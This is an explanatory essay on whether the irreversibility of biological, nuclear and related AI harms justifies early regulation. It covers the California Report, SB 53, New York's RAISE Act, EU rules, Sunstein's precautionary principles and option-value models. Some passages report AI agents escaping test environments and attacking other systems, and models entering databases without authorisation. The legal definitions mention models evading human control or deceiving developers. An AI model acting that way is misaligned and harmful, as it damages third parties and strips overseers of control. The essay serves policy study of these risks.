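# Irreversible Harm from AI as a Reason to Govern Early: Biological and Nuclear Threats

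## The claim that some AI harms must be prevented because they cannot be undone

Some policy analysts argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to irreversible harms, above all biological and nuclear ones, and that governments should therefore have rules in place before any such harm occurs. The best-known statement of this view is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics whom the governor of California had asked for advice. The report states that without proper safeguards powerful AI could induce "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", but adds that experts disagree on how probable these risks are. The possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to act early, though this disagreement leaves open how strong a reason it is.

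### How the California Report came about

The California Report grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on the developers of the largest AI models and on the companies supplying the computing power to train them. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the means to switch off any model they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The attorney general could have held them liable only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Stein and Harris, *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, 2025). OpenAI, Meta, Google and the model-sharing company Hugging Face publicly criticised the bill, while Elon Musk backed it (Jackson, *California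 Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, 2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting to the way it selected models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a threshold of cost and computing power would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, while burdening large models that did harmless work. He feared this would give the public a "false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but wanted any framework to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems can do and how their capabilities are likely to develop.

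On the same day, Newsom named three people who would help provide it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024): Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and took public comments. Newsom's office released the final text on 17 June 2025. The accompanying statement, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Governor of California, 2025), was aimed at Washington because Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

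Journalists covering California's AI policy report led with irreversible harms. Jackson's headline said experts were calling for a law against them, and Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, a repost of a magazine article, also used the phrase. The report itself was more guarded, stating that it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or ...". The repost also quoted the report's description of the cost of inaction as "extremely high", but the report said this would be true if the people who foresee the most extreme risks are right, which it described as uncertain. The report applied the word "irreversible" not only to catastrophes but also to the damage that lawsuits did to tobacco companies' reputations.

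In September 2025 Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which drew on the group's recommendations. Large developers must now publish their safety frameworks, and companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A year later, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. Newsom responded by ordering state agencies to draft stricter proposals, including the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order did not itself impose a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include state-set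 baseline standards, mandatory independent testing and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Singer, Cuéllar, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that risks once hypothetical had become documented concerns. They cited cases in which models had found and exploited software vulnerabilities or entered databases without authorisation. Such incidents are good evidence that AI systems can do unplanned damage outside a laboratory. They are much weaker evidence about epidemics or nuclear war, and they don't show that the harm is irreversible, since a company can patch its software and restore a database.

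### Frontier models, marginal risk and uplift

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change quickly. Bommasani and colleagues included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among their examples in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. A model that is no longer at the frontier keeps any dangerous abilities it had, so a rule that covers only current frontier models will cover a shrinking share of the capable models people can use.

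The weapons at issue are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The argument from irreversibility relies mostly on biological and nuclear weapons, because an epidemic can spread far beyond the site of an attack and a nuclear exchange could destroy whole cities within hours.

Harm of this kind would be both catastrophic, meaning very large, and irreversible, meaning that nobody could restore the earlier state, or could do so only at prohibitive cost or after a very long time. A harm can have one of these properties without the other. If a national power grid failed for a week, the economic loss might be enormous, but engineers would still restore the supply. The extinction of an obscure beetle is permanent, though few people would call it a catastrophe.

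How much AI contributes to such harms is a separate question. Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. A chatbot that recites general biology found in any textbook adds almost no risk, while one that could replace years of laboratory training would add a great deal. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to centre their reasoning on marginal risk.

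Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's performance of a task when AI helps. In a typical experiment, researchers give one group an AI model and internet access, give a comparable group only internet access, and compare the results. Some alarming test results do not measure uplift. For example, Bommasani and colleagues cited an evaluation in which o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but that result does not show how much better a novice would do with the model than with a search engine. Even large uplift on a laboratory task does not show that an attack is likely, since an attacker also needs intent, materials and time.

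### Rules before harm and remedies after it

Much of the law on dangerous products applies after harm has occurred, through compensation, fines and prosecution. This has advantages, because a court knows what happened and can ask who caused it, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take care beforehand. Early governance consists of rules, duties or commitments that apply before anyone has observed the harm they address. SB 1047 contained both kinds of measure. Its requirements for safety plans and a shutdown capability would have applied from the start, while its liability provisions would have applied only after something had gone badly wrong.

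Remedies applied after a harm work least well when money cannot repair the loss. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. American tobacco companies reached their master settlement with the states in 1998 and paid an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the following 25 years, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. The payments shifted the costs of the epidemic onto the companies but could not bring back the people who had died. An engineered pathogen might do its damage in months instead of decades, and that damage might exceed what any company could pay.

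Stein and Harris criticised the California Report on this point. They wanted legislators to write liability for AI companies into law, and complained that the report had no substantive discussion of it. If California leaves the matter to the courts, they argued, the cases might take years, perhaps more than a decade, and a ruling might come after the irreversible harms that the report itself describes. Their proposal is in a sense a mixture, because the legislature would pass the rule in advance but companies would pay only after harm. The protection would come from companies' fear of paying.

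The idea that permanent damage justifies action under uncertainty is much older than the AI debate. Its standard wording comes from environmental policy, in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The signatories agreed that where "there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ...". Lawyers and policymakers call this rule the precautionary principle.

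The weak version of the precautionary principle is fairly modest. It rules out one excuse for delay but prescribes no particular measure, and it protects only cost-effective measures. It also concerns the environment, so anyone who invokes it for AI is arguing by analogy. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such weak versions "unobjectionable and important". He criticized a stronger version, which demands regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high.

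He objected that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because regulation carries risks too. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. A tighter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. On the most pessimistic estimate he cites, spending that much could cause perhaps 30 deaths by making people poorer. A comparable AI case would be a safety rule that also slowed vaccine research.

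### The argument and who disputes it

The argument for acting early has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Certain harms cannot be undone.
2. AI raises the probability of such harms enough to matter.
3. Remedies after the event come too late.
4. Measures available now would reduce the risk at acceptable cost.

Therefore governments should act now, before the harm occurs.

The value of a rule that acts only on AI depends heavily on marginal risk, because the rule cannot remove more risk than AI adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI adds a one in ten thousand chance each year of an epidemic that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, and a rule that halved the added risk would be worth up to $500 million a year. If AI adds only a one in a million chance, the same rule is worth up to $5 million a year. This calculation gives no extra weight to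 permanence, so anyone who thinks a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one of equal size would be willing to pay more.

Few dispute that some harms cannot be undone, at least where people die, but there is disagreement about how probable such harms are. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts thought AI-enabled biological attacks and similar dangers were decades away, while others believed society-wide harm could arise within months. They judged the evidence inconclusive but growing. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both companies were judging their own models, which they know best, and outsiders had limited means of checking those judgements.

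Newsom accepted in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and Stein and Harris think the courts are too slow. People who trust in resilience, meaning society's ability to detect, absorb and recover from harm, are less convinced that remedies must come too late. A death is permanent, but health authorities can sometimes stop an outbreak after the first cases, so action can still be useful after an irreversible harm has begun. How useful it is depends largely on how much warning there is.

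Both sides in the fight over SB 1047 wanted safe AI, and they disagreed mostly about how much the bill's measures would achieve and whether that was worth the drawbacks. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but welcomed the veto because it believed this bill would have stifled innovation. Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails.

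These disagreements lead to three positions. Those who would act before any damage occurs accept all four premises and treat uncertainty about the probability as a reason to act quickly. Others accept that remedies may come too late but regard the probability as unsettled. They would start with rules that impose little burden and produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting. They would tighten these rules when an agreed trigger occurs, meaning an observable finding that sets off a specified protective measure. The California Report and SB 53 are close to this view. Those who would wait for evidence doubt that AI has yet added enough risk to justify special restrictions on it. They would rather spend on defences that work whatever the source of the harm, such as disease surveillance and vaccines.

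Newsom's position has changed. In 2024 he rejected a shutdown requirement for lack of evidence, and in 2025 he signed a law designed to produce such evidence. By November 2026, the state's recommendations again included the shutdown power, and he was telling the public that "California isn't waiting until it is too late".

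## What makes a harm irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in a literal sense because time runs in one direction, as Sunstein (2008) pointed out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never recover those working hours. If officials delay an oil project in Alaska for five years, the oil can never arrive on its original date. If losses of this kind justified early government action, almost any ordinary choice would justify it too, so the argument from irreversibility needs a stricter meaning of the word.

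Whether a harm counts as irreversible depends largely on how one describes the event. If a state builds a highway across a field in May, it can never use the field for anything else that May, but a later government can tear up the road. Sunstein therefore doubted that a clear line separates reversible from irreversible effects, and suggested asking what it would cost to restore the earlier state. Developed land can often be restored at considerable expense, and even a lost forest can grow back. In extreme cases, the cost is prohibitive or no amount of money would be enough. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, added an intermediate case, where people can do something about the loss but the remedy falls short, or outsiders can never know whether it does. A usable definition therefore has to include cost and time as well as impossibility.

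### Lost options and unique goods

Sunstein thought that environmentalists who call a harm irreversible have one of two ideas in mind. One, from economics, is the loss of future options. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting, without yet knowing what the standing forest is worth. If they wait, they can still log it next year, but if they log it now, they can't undo the decision. Waiting is therefore worth something even if they eventually decide to log. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

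Fisher later named three conditions for waiting to have value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, at least one of the choices must be irreversible, and the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, since there is no point in waiting if nobody expects to learn anything.

Climate change is Sunstein's main example of a lost option. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and their concentration can keep rising even while annual emissions fall. A country that makes modest cuts now keeps the option of limiting warming more cheaply later if the damage is at the high end of forecasts. How much it should spend to keep that option depends on the estimated costs and benefits.

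The other idea comes from environmental ethics and concerns unique things. Sunstein's example is the extinction of a species, such as tigers or elephants. People do not value tigers the way they value money, so no payment would make up for losing them. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable with money. Similarly, an artificial watercourse would not fully replace a wild river, even if it carried the same water, because part of the river's value comes from its origins and history.

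Being unique does not make a good infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect an endangered species, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others. Uniqueness therefore does not determine which policy to choose, though decision-makers should recognise what kind of thing they are trading away. Option value, by contrast, can justify a definite premium.

Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) extended both ideas to public health, with examples including avian flu and antibiotic overuse. Antibiotic overuse fits the idea of lost options well, because each unnecessary prescription slightly raises the chance that the drug will fail when a patient needs it.

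Precautions can be irreversible too. Sunstein noted that a country trying to cut its use of fossil fuels may turn to nuclear power, which carries lasting risks, and that a firm cannot recover what it has spent on new equipment. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility are reasons to spend less on climate policy now, because that spending is hard to undo. Sunstein weighed the irreversible losses on both sides and disagreed, because he judged the losses from warming to be greater.

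### Size, speed and permanence

An irreversible harm can be small. Sunstein observed that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. He described irreversibility as an amplifier, which makes a serious harm worse but adds little to a trivial one. American courts apply a similar test. Someone who asks for an emergency order to stop a project has to show that the harm would be both irreparable and serious.

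Societies can mostly recover from very large harms. World economic output fell by about 3% in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and passed its earlier level in 2021. Hiroshima had more inhabitants by the late 1950s than before the atomic bomb destroyed it. The deaths in the pandemic and the bombing cannot be undone, so whether a catastrophe counts as reversible often depends on whether one is thinking of the victims or the surviving society.

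A single murder is irreversible for the victim, but researchers who study the worst disasters usually judge irreversibility by whether society can recover. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of risk. A global catastrophic risk could kill at least 10% of the world's population, or alter humanity's future course, but recovery remains possible. An existential risk could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. They acknowledge that the 10% threshold is arbitrary and that other researchers have proposed 25%. In a world of about eight billion people, 10% is 800 million deaths. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, so a disaster 40 times as deadly as the highest of those estimates could still count as recoverable.

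How fast a harm spreads is separate from whether it can be reversed. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of the machines on the internet within a day, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, but engineers cleaned the machines within days. The network's insecure design had become entrenched gradually, and it was largely irreversible because too much had been built around it by then.

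People easily confuse irreversibility with permanence. A harm is permanent if it lasts forever, and irreversible if nobody can undo it. Smallpox had infected people for many centuries and would probably have continued to, but vaccinators wiped it out, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Conversely, much of the carbon dioxide now in the atmosphere will eventually leave it without human help, so the change is not permanent, but this will take so long that people alive today can treat the change as irreversible.

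### Five cases

The threats in the AI debate differ in what would be impossible to restore, how long the loss would last, and when it would become unavoidable.

In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The trains were soon running again, but the deaths and the damage to some survivors' health were permanent. The harm became irreversible within minutes of the release, although doctors could still save many of those exposed. After that the damage did not grow, because sarin does not reproduce.

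Deaths from a biological or nuclear attack are irreversible, but so are deaths on the road, and governments accept a certain number of those in exchange for the use of cars. Advocates of early AI rules therefore need a further reason to treat AI differently, such as the number of victims or the difficulty of stopping the harm once it has started.

A pathogen that spreads by itself can cause an epidemic that kills people, and the disease may also keep circulating. It may circulate for only a few months, if health authorities stamp out the outbreak, or for centuries. People can sometimes reverse the spread of a disease, as they did with smallpox, but only after a very long time and with a good vaccine.

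An outbreak becomes irreversible when infections spread faster than authorities can find and isolate infected people, and nobody can see that moment as it passes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of people infected doubles every four days and that doctors recognise the new disease 20 days after the first infection, when 32 people have caught it. If officials need another 20 days to organise a response, the number reaches 1,024. Most of those infections would have happened before anyone chose a policy, though whether officials could still contain the outbreak would depend on the pathogen and on how well they had prepared.

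**A nuclear exchange.** Hiroshima recovered partly because the rest of Japan could help rebuild it. After an exchange of hundreds of weapons, there might be little undamaged country left to help, and rebuilding the cities might take decades. Smoke from the burning cities could also block sunlight for years and disrupt food production worldwide. Stauffer and colleagues treat this as one way a war could cause a global collapse from which humanity never recovers.

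A commander cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch, and an intercontinental one takes about half an hour to arrive. The point of no return for that missile is therefore its launch, or the order to launch if nobody countermands it. A nuclear war has no single point of no return, because leaders could still stop after the first explosions, and each launch they held back would spare lives.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. The developer can delete the original file but not the copies that others have downloaded. Likewise, a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous cannot be withdrawn from people who already have copies.

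When a developer uploads a model publicly, there is a point, either at the upload or within hours of it, after which nobody can regain control over who has it. That loss is indefinite. The upload itself injures no one, though, and misuse may come years later or perhaps never. A published method could also become much less dangerous while remaining public, through better vaccines or stricter checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Of the five cases, this one best fits the idea of lost options, because the developer can no longer add safeguards after learning that the model needs them.

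**Mirror bacteria.** Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such cells, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe.

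Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they would probably miss much of a mirror bacterium. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to infect it. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and persist in the environment. Nobody knows how to remove an established microbe from the world's soils and oceans, so the harm could be permanent and could include the loss of whole species. Mirror bacteria are the clearest case of both of Sunstein's ideas.

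The harm would become irreversible when a mirror cell able to grow outside the laboratory first escaped, or arguably when someone published a working method for making one. The group estimated in 2024 that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. Nobody has built one, so the forecast of disaster rests on reasoning from known biology. Researchers can safely test how immune cells react to single mirror molecules, but settling the question would require building a mirror bacterium, which the group wants nobody to do.

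### When the point of no return comes before the damage

In all five cases, at least some of the loss becomes unavoidable before anyone sees it. The delay is minutes after a sarin release, about half an hour after a missile launch, possibly weeks in an epidemic, and possibly years after a model's weights are published. A rule that takes effect only when the damage is visible will come at least that long too late to prevent that loss. This is the strongest link between irreversibility and early action, and it would hold even if the harm were no larger than others that governments handle afterwards.

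American judges met the same difficulty in environmental cases. Federal law requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead. Sunstein recounts how Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained in 1989 why a court might halt a project when the agency had failed to do so properly. Officials are reluctant to tear down what they have nearly finished, so a careless early decision raises the risk to the environment well before construction begins, and a later study may change nothing. Breyer thought courts should take this risk into account but need not always halt such projects.

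The timing argument is strongest for those of the five cases where people can identify the point of no return in advance and a rule can reach the person about to cross it. Publishing model weights meets both conditions, because a known company makes a deliberate decision on a particular day. Building a mirror bacterium also meets them, as long as few laboratories have the skill. An attacker releasing a pathogen is unlikely to obey a rule about pathogens, so an early rule would have to cover the tools and materials the attacker needs. An early point of no return also does not show that harm will follow, since developers have published many open-weight models without a catastrophe.

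### What the legal definitions test for

The laws that now govern frontier models mostly measure harm by the number of victims and the dollar value of damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses "catastrophic risk" as its central term and does not contain the word "irreversible".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally referred to "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic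 risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's definition of that term almost word for word.

The European Union's AI Act defines the term "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies that sign it more detail on how to apply the term.

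| Clause | California Legislature, SB 53 | New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended | European Commission, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Harm to people | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | Same | Negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no number |
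| Economic harm | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring falls in share value | Same | Significant impact on the EU market, with no sum |
| Extent | A single incident | Same | Impact that can spread at scale across the value chain |
| AI's part | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evasion of human control | Same | A risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
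| Public information | Excluded if available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model | Same | No such exclusion in the definition |
| Reversibility | No test | No test | A contributing characteristic, not an essential one |

The American definitions include some harms that people could largely undo. An AI-assisted attack that seriously injured 51 people would meet the threshold even if they all recovered. Destroying insured buildings worth more than $1 billion would also meet it, even if their owners later rebuilt them. (The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a summary for legislators, mentions only deaths at one point, but the statute includes serious injuries.)

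They also leave out some irreversible harms. An attack that killed 40 people would not qualify. The extinction of a wild species probably would not either, unless it also injured people or destroyed enough property. Because the harm must arise from a single incident, ten unconnected attacks that killed 20 people each would not qualify, even if every attacker had used the same published model. That restriction fits poorly with open weights, because one irrevocable decision to release them may lead to many separate harms.

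The exclusion for public information is a form of marginal-risk test. The law does not count the risk from a model repeating what is already in a textbook. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival company's model, so developers cannot use each other's releases of the same dangerous information as an excuse.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable risks before any harm has occurred. The related term "critical safety incident", which determines what a developer must report, mostly covers events that have already caused harm. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the theft counts as such an incident only once it results in death or bodily injury. By then it may be far too late to prevent irreversible harm. According to the Assembly committee's summary, legislators met objections by narrowing certain categories of incident to those that actually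 result in harm. Only one of the four categories in the final law, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, requires no injury or other harm. New York's amended act has the same four categories.

The European code is the only one of the three texts to mention reversibility. It lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which repeat the AI Act's definition, and six contributing ones. One of the six is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers permanent changes and lasting ones that would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". This is close to Sunstein's sliding scale of cost. The code lists speed as a separate contributing characteristic.

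However, reversibility makes little difference to how the code treats biological and nuclear weapons, because companies that sign it must always treat CBRN risks as systemic. Reversibility matters more for risks that companies must identify themselves, such as those to the environment, which the two American definitions protect only as property.

Counting victims and dollars has a practical advantage. A company can estimate before releasing a model whether an attack might injure more than 50 people, and a court can check the number afterwards. Proving in advance that nobody could ever repair the damage would be much harder. But counting leaves out timing, which is where irreversibility matters most for early governance.

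In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues warn of irreversible harm from AI in both the executive summary and the introduction, but they define "irreversible" in neither place, and the report has no glossary. They also apply the word to the climate damage that energy companies' researchers had forecast, a use that fits Sunstein's idea of lost options. Their warning about AI could refer to deaths, the collapse of a society or a lost chance to control the technology, and each reading would call for rules at a different time. A government might still act to prevent deaths after a dangerous model is public, for instance by restricting the materials an attacker needs, but to keep control of the model itself, it would have to act before the developer uploads the weights.

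## The case for acting before any damage occurs

A government that restricts a technology before it has hurt anyone gives up some of the technology's benefits but gains time to find out how dangerous it is. People who favour acting early think this is worthwhile when the possible harm is irreversible. Their argument requires only that the probability of disaster be above some break-even point, so it can hold even if disaster is unlikely.

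### What waiting is worth

The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in 1974, the year Arrow and Fisher published their work on irreversible decisions. He showed that officials who plan for the average outcome will choose irreversible projects too often, because the average leaves out what they could learn before committing.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new technology yields benefits worth 100 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it now causes a permanent loss of 1,500. Adopting it now brings 200 in benefits and an expected loss of 150, so an official who looked only at the net value of 50 would adopt it.

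But suppose officials can wait one period, learn whether the technology is dangerous, and adopt it only if it is safe. They give up the first period's benefit of 100 and have a 90% chance of gaining 100 in the second, so waiting is worth 90. Adopting now is worth only 50, even though the technology is probably safe.

To find the break-even point, write p for the probability that the technology is dangerous and set the two values equal:

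200 − 1,500p = 100 × (1 − p)

The break-even probability is p = 100/1,400, or about 7.1%. Above that, officials should wait. The break-even point falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 150,000 instead of 1,500, waiting would be better at any probability above about 1 in 1,500. This is why people who fear an engineered epidemic are not much reassured to hear that one is unlikely. It is also a weakness of the argument, because anyone can justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough loss. Advocates still need some evidence that the probability is not far below the break-even point.

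The result also depends on what officials learn by waiting. If they learn nothing, they face the same 10% risk a period later with only one period of benefits left. Adopting then would bring a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 150, so they would do better never to adopt, and they would end up with nothing instead of the 50 expected from adopting immediately. If tests never flag a safe technology as dangerous but sometimes miss a dangerous one, waiting is worthwhile only if they detect the danger more than 71% of the time. A pause during which nobody runs good tests is therefore hard to defend on these grounds.

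Suppose instead that the harm is 150 for each period of use and that officials can stop it by withdrawing the technology after the first period. If the technology is safe, they gain 200. If it is dangerous, they gain 100 and lose 150 before withdrawing it, a net loss of 50. Adopting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 50 = 175, nearly twice the 90 from waiting.

Most of that improvement comes from making the harm smaller. We can isolate the effect of reversibility by keeping the total loss at 1,500 but spreading it evenly, at 750 a period, and again letting officials stop after the first. Adopting now is then worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 650 = 115, which still beats waiting, so the ability to stop halfway is enough to change the decision.

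Publishing an AI model's weights resembles the permanent version of the example, while offering the model through a company's own service resembles the version that officials can stop, since the company can switch the service off. The same reasoning can therefore support delaying publication of the weights while allowing the service. The comparison is imperfect because a company cannot take back dangerous instructions that a customer has already received.

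The example also assumes that waiting prevents the loss. If a rival country adopts the technology anyway and the loss falls on everyone, the country that waited faces the same expected loss of 150 and gains only 90 in benefits, for a total of −60. It would have done better to adopt. This is the main reason many advocates of early action want international rules.

### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

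In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a loss would be irreversible and regulators lack information about how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to pay for an option, accepting some cost now to be able to prevent the harm later. The principle also limits how much they should pay. In the first version of the example, waiting is better than adopting by 40, so officials could spend up to 40 on tests during the delay.

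Cass Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. He gave three reasons for it. People tend to neglect disasters that are very large but improbable. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And in some cases the probability of disaster is unknown, so regulators cannot calculate an expected loss.

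The first principle has little force unless people expect to learn more. The second depends on the size of the harm, so it applies even if regulators will never know more than they do today. Logging a redwood forest could fall under the first without being a catastrophe. An epidemic that killed tens of millions of people would fall under the second even if society later recovered completely. Advocates of early AI rules can appeal to both principles, because an engineered epidemic would be very large, its deaths would be permanent, and people are still learning how much AI contributes to the risk.

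The two principles can also support different measures. Keeping options open usually means taking a temporary step, such as withholding a model's weights until testers have finished. Guarding against a catastrophe may mean building lasting protection, including vaccine factories and disease surveillance, which would also help in a natural epidemic. Someone could fully accept the second principle and still prefer spending money on resilience to restricting AI.

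When regulators cannot estimate a probability, they can choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule economists call maximin. Suppose in the example that regulators would learn nothing by waiting, so the only choices are adopting now and never adopting. The worst outcome of adopting is a net loss of 1,300, while never adopting always gives zero. Regulators following maximin would therefore reject the technology, although its expected value is positive. They would reject it even if the benefits were a hundred times larger, as long as the possible loss still exceeded them. Few people follow this rule in daily life, because it would rule out ordinary activities that carry a small risk of death, such as crossing a road.

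Early action is harder to justify once officials count the worst outcomes of caution. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. He hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, each year of delay would lead to deaths, which are also irreversible. An advocate of early action has to argue that a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the catastrophe it might prevent, after allowing for how likely each is.

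### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman extended this reasoning from a single decision to a whole economy. Their model has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a disaster. Their examples include mass unemployment, AI-assisted cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy.

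At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, the belief falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman start with a belief of 20% and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After ten years without a disaster, the belief drops to about 13%, and after twenty, to about 8%.

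If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Returning to the old technology would then be preferable, but with probability η a sector cannot do so. For example, once language models are part of secondary education, removing them may be impossible even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

A planner acting for the whole society should therefore switch a sector to the new technology only when

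this year's gain in output > μ × λ × η × the loss from being unable to switch back

The last term is the present value of all later damage and of the old technology's lost output, minus what the new technology would still produce. Multiplying it by μ, λ and η gives the expected loss from using the technology this year.

This argument depends entirely on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and so would the right-hand side, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive, however likely the disaster. If some sectors cannot switch back, gradual adoption is better, because sectors that have not yet adopted the technology when a disaster comes escape the damage. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so more sectors meet the condition for adoption, starting with those where the damage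 would be smallest.

Acemoglu and Lensman tried the model with rough numbers. They assumed that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that the yearly damage in an affected sector would be between one and five times its output, and that half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years and 78% after 40. If no sector could switch back, the share after 40 years would be 32%.

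They also found that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. With growth of 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that with rapid growth, most of the benefits come far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them, while a disaster could spoil all the later ones.

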